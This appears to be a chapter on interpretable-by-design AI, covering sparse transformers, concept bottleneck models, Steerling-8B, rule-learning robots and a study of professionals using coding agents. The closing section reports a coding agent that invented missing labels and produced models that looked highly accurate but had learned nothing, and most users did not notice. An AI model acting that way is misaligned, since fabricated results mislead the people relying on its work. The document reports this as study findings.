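Even passing every test would show only that an explainer is reliable. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every scientific question correctly without giving reasons. They argue that people should use its answers, but that a world that depended on it would have knowledge without understanding. Understanding, they say, requires that a community's members can explain a claim, challenge it and reject it if necessary, and carry on without the AI system.

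Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works. Heidari and Mohseni would record such results as verified but not yet understood and give priority to explaining them, but they do not conclude that people should wait for an explanation before using them. Many of the Go moves professionals now play would belong in that category, since players can confirm with KataGo that the moves work but cannot always explain them.

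## Building systems whose parts people can read

Engineers can restrict a system during training so that people can read its parts from the start, rather than trying to explain the system once it is finished. This usually makes the system less capable or requires more computing or human effort. The system may also remain hard to understand, because readable parts can still combine in ways nobody can follow, and further learning can make the parts unreadable again.

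### Networks with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron is connected to everything it could read from or write to. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, which removes those connections. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

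Training began with a full network. After each step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. This discourages superposition because a neuron with few connections cannot easily spread a concept across many other neurons.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do it well while all other components stayed frozen at their average activations. They then counted the connections in each circuit and did the same for an ordinary model that predicted Python code equally well. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so these circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

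In one task, the model has to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP activates two neurons. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
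2. At the end of the text, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

Unlike the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, this account has no error terms and explains which positions the attention head attends to.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens gives 0.2, and a flat list of the same length gives 0.1. But a nested list of 40 tokens gives only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of error from the circuit, and the full model did make it on long lists. Predicting an unfamiliar failure is much better evidence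 of understanding than a diagram of the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability also made this error.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights made it more capable and more readable, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team had chosen ones that looked simple.

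Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the capabilities of frontier models, so they also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's representation of quotation type and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A second test had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

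### What the remaining connections do

A circuit shows how parts of a network combine for one task, but an explanation of how they combine in general has to cover every input. For example, the four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a single weight has one function across all the text a model processes. They set the weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe what those places had in common. They then tested the description on new text. A description passed if restoring the weight only where the description applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. For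 example, if removing the weight raised the model's error from 2.000 to 2.004, restoring it where the description applied had to bring the error down to 2.001 or lower.

About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed the test reliably, as did about 10% in a sparse model trained on simple stories. The figures were 1.5% for an ordinary version of the story model and 0.4% for a small Pythia model. The sparse story model comes from Drori (2026), who kept the output stage dense, which reduced the model's ability less than making everything sparse would have. Sparse training helps, but most of the connections that remain in these sparse models still have no short description that holds everywhere. Some may have a longer description, which this test would miss.

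A less demanding restriction is to limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP but only the eight strongest active at any token. They tested how readable the neurons were by having a language model describe each one, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. On 14 of 15 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's confidence in its prediction, and the median was 12.

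The ordinary model in this comparison had an eighth as many neurons per layer. But Korznikov and colleagues estimate that, within the sizes they tried, going from 64 active neurons to eight requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide for the same performance. When they trained an ordinary layer to imitate a sparse one, each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, so they could observe superposition arising from compression. Their restriction does not apply to the attention heads, which control what information reaches the neurons, so part of the combining mechanism is no easier to read than before.

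Further training need not undo either restriction. Engineers can keep setting small weights to zero, or keep only eight neurons active, for as long as the model learns. The number of connections or active neurons then stays the same, but what they do can change, so people would still have to check whether old circuits work the same way.

### Networks forced through named concepts

People still have to work out what each part of a sparse network stands for. In a concept bottleneck model, engineers choose the names first. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines such a model as two functions in a row:

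ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first function turns an input x into values for a list of named concepts, and the second computes the answer ŷ from those values alone. Training uses examples labelled with both the correct concepts and the correct answer. For the kitchen robot, x could be a camera image, the concepts could be "near the edge" and "full", and the answer could be whether to move the cup. If the second function, f, is a weighted sum, the robot's owner can see how much each concept contributed to the answer, or change a concept's value and see what happens to the answer.

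Unfortunately, the values can carry more than their names suggest. Suppose the robot should move glass cups but not steel ones, and the list has no concept for material. The network could learn to give "near the edge" a value of 0.97 for a glass cup and 0.91 for a steel one. A person would read both as "yes", but f can use the difference. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) credits Mahinpei and colleagues with showing in 2021 that models can exploit such in-between values. It defines this form of leakage as

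I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

where I is the amount of information one quantity gives about another, c is the concept's true value and y is the correct answer. Checking the concepts for accuracy would not reveal the problem, because both cups really are near the edge.

A better check is to replace the model's concept values with the true ones. The accuracy of f should then stay the same or improve if f relies on what the concepts mean, and fall if it relies on hidden information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports strong leakage in one existing design and no sign of it in a new one. A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, and the one with almost no leakage scores that low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

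Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the cup example, but the robot could then no longer take the material into account. Making a model rely entirely on an incomplete list of concepts can substantially reduce its accuracy. Some designers therefore add a pathway for information that the named concepts don't cover, as *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

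### Thirty-three thousand names

The company Guide Labs has built a language model of this mixed kind with 8 billion weights. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how it works. A transformer processes the text in the usual layers, and just before the output the model splits the result h into three parts:

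h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,000 named concepts, u is a similar sum for unnamed concepts the model found itself, and ε is the remainder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* puts the number of unnamed concepts at about 100,000. The score of each possible token is the exact sum of contributions from these three parts. If "glass" gets 3.0 from named concepts, 2.0 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder, concepts account for 5.0 / 5.5, or 91%, of its score. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* puts the actual share at over 84%, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it does not show how much of the score people can read.

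The company could not have labelled over a trillion tokens by hand, so it built an automatic system to create the list of concepts and apply it. In a small test, people rated how well names fitted the concepts, giving the automatic names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names suggested by other people 3.50. The developers often replaced the model's own concept values with the labelled ones during training to limit leakage.

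On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The penalty for adding concepts did not grow with scale, and larger models did better on the developers' measures of readability. This is evidence against the common assumption that a more capable model must be harder to read. But those measures cover only the concept stage. Anyone can follow the final sum, but an ordinary transformer computes which concepts go into it, and that computation is as hard to explain as in any other language model.

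*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could use the named concepts to correct mistakes. A doctor wrote 132 descriptions of medical hazards, and Steerling-8B missed 85 of them. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. Their best setting corrected 17 of the missed cases but spoiled 25 of the 47 that the model had got right. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, so the names gave no advantage. Oddly, the best setting turned the hazard concepts off, which suggests that the change mostly disturbed the model. Madsen and colleagues' method, which also acts on earlier layers, might work better.

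Further training is a particular risk for named concepts. Madsen and colleagues point out that training a model to predict text can make its concept values carry extra information. If someone fine-tuned the model without concept labels, the meanings of the concepts would drift while their names stayed the same.

### A robot that adds to its own rules

A robot can also store some of its knowledge as statements that people can read. Sridharan (2023), in *Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics*, describes a robot that plans with explicit rules and learns new ones. One of its tasks is to fetch a cup:

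1. A person asks the robot, which is in the study, to bring a cup there. One of its rules is that cups are usually in the kitchen, so it plans to go there, pick up a cup, come back and put it down.
2. The robot tries to pick up a cup and fails. Its rules predicted that the cup would now be in its hand, so a rule must be missing.
3. It simulates the same action from different starting situations and records when the prediction fails. From these records it builds a decision tree, turns the well-supported branches into candidate rules, and keeps those that also hold for new examples.
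4. The cup was heavy and the robot's arm is light, so it learns this rule:

   impossible pickup(robot, C) if arm(robot, light), weight(C, heavy)

5. When someone asks why it did not do something, the robot looks for rules that forbid the action, checks which of their conditions were true, and puts those into a sentence.

When asked during a task with blocks why it had not put a block on a tennis ball, the robot answered, "Because the tennis ball has an irregular surface." It could use the same procedure to explain that it left the cup because the cup is heavy and its arm is light. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* adds that each learned rule weakens if the robot does not use or relearn it, and that the robot eventually deletes weak rules.

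To test the learning, Sridharan removed five rules and ran the procedure 20 times. The robot recovered 78% of the missing rules exactly, or 95% if extra, irrelevant conditions do not count as errors. The learned rules greatly improved its plans:

| Plans | Real scenes, before learning | Real scenes, after | Simulated scenes, before | Simulated scenes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As short as possible | 40% | 90% | 14% | 30% |
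| Correct but longer | 11% | 10% | 46% | 70% |
| Incorrect | 49% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

The robot's explanations of its actions also improved. In real scenes, they included 67% of the relevant facts before learning and 95% afterwards. The designer decided which facts were relevant, and no outside users judged the answers. The real scenes contained only five to seven objects. The comparison was with the same robot without the missing rules, so the results do not show how it would perform against a robot that learns everything with neural networks.

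This design comes closest to combining its parts in a way people can read, because one general logical procedure combines any set of rules. The robot also answers questions using the same rules it planned with. It receives new knowledge in readable form, although an engineer would have to keep a copy of deleted rules to explain old decisions. Thousands of readable rules could still have joint consequences that nobody foresees, especially since one new exception can overturn an earlier conclusion. Neural networks interpret some of what the robot sees, and it can't explain how they do so in a comparable way.

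### Whether explainable agents need a knowledge base

In *Explaining Explaining* (2024), Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues argue that any agent that has to explain its reasoning needs explicit knowledge at its core. They write that generative AI techniques "are, and will remain, unexplainable". They would still use machine learning for tasks that nobody needs a robot to explain, such as moving an arm or keeping its balance.

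In their demonstration, a simulated drone and ground vehicle look for a man's lost keys. Before starting, the ground vehicle checks what information it needs. It already has the type of object, keys, so it asks what they look like and where he last saw them. Panels on the screen show how it has interpreted each message, what it plans to do next and why. The panels do not explain how the robots move within each area, because learned components handle that.

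The usual reply is that learned systems perform better. Sridharan, who also favours explicit rules, says that deep networks are the state of the art for various robotics problems. Nirenburg and colleagues report no success rates for their robots, which search zones that someone marked out in advance. Someone also has to supply an agent's knowledge, and expert systems struggled with this. Robots controlled by learned systems can act sensibly in kitchens they have never seen. A knowledge-based design would have to do the same before most developers accepted lower performance in exchange for explanations.

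The claim that learned systems will always be unexplainable is too strong, since researchers have already explained some small circuits completely. The proposed division of labour also leaves some errors hidden, because clear reasoning will not reveal a mistake made by a learned component it relies on, such as one that recognises objects.

### Understanding the work or finishing it

Readable parts help only if people have the time and knowledge to understand them. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company as each worked with a coding agent for 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, and participants were told this in their instructions.

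Left to itself, the agent tended to invent the missing information. It might label everyone who worked long hours as leaving, for example, and then use working hours to predict who would leave. The resulting model looks about 90% accurate or better but has learned nothing about real departures. Fifteen participants got as far as a trained model. Eleven of those models had this fault, and none of their makers noticed.

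The researchers classified seven sessions as ending in human understanding and 12 as ending in task completion. The remaining participant declined to build anything.

| How the session ended | Sessions | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human understanding | 7 | 23% | 62% |
| Task completion | 12 | 74% | 52% |

Completeness measures how many of the required pieces people produced, and validity measures whether the analysis made sense. Two designers completed everything but could not answer any questions about what they had made. A data scientist who answered every question correctly completed only an eighth of the task.

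These numbers are small, and Ma and colleagues present them as a source of hypotheses. Five of the seven people who understood their work by the end of the session were experts, and nobody assigned participants to a way of working, so the study cannot show that trying to understand made anyone slower. The difference in validity could easily be due to chance. A longer session might also have favoured the people who understood their work, since they could have repaired it more easily.

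Participants could read every line of the agent's code, but reading it was not enough to understand it. One designer kept reading after saying, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". She and another designer who tried to read line by line both scored only 38% for validity. The participants who understood their work best usually built it in small steps and questioned the agent's choices as they went.

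*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) proposes that engineers plan for this effort at the outset by deciding who needs to understand what, and for what purpose, and then setting aside time and resources for it. Zhu, Lu and Ding have so far worked through only two hypothetical cases. They argue that the effort could be worthwhile even if people no longer needed to check an AI system's work, because people would still have to decide what they wanted it to do.
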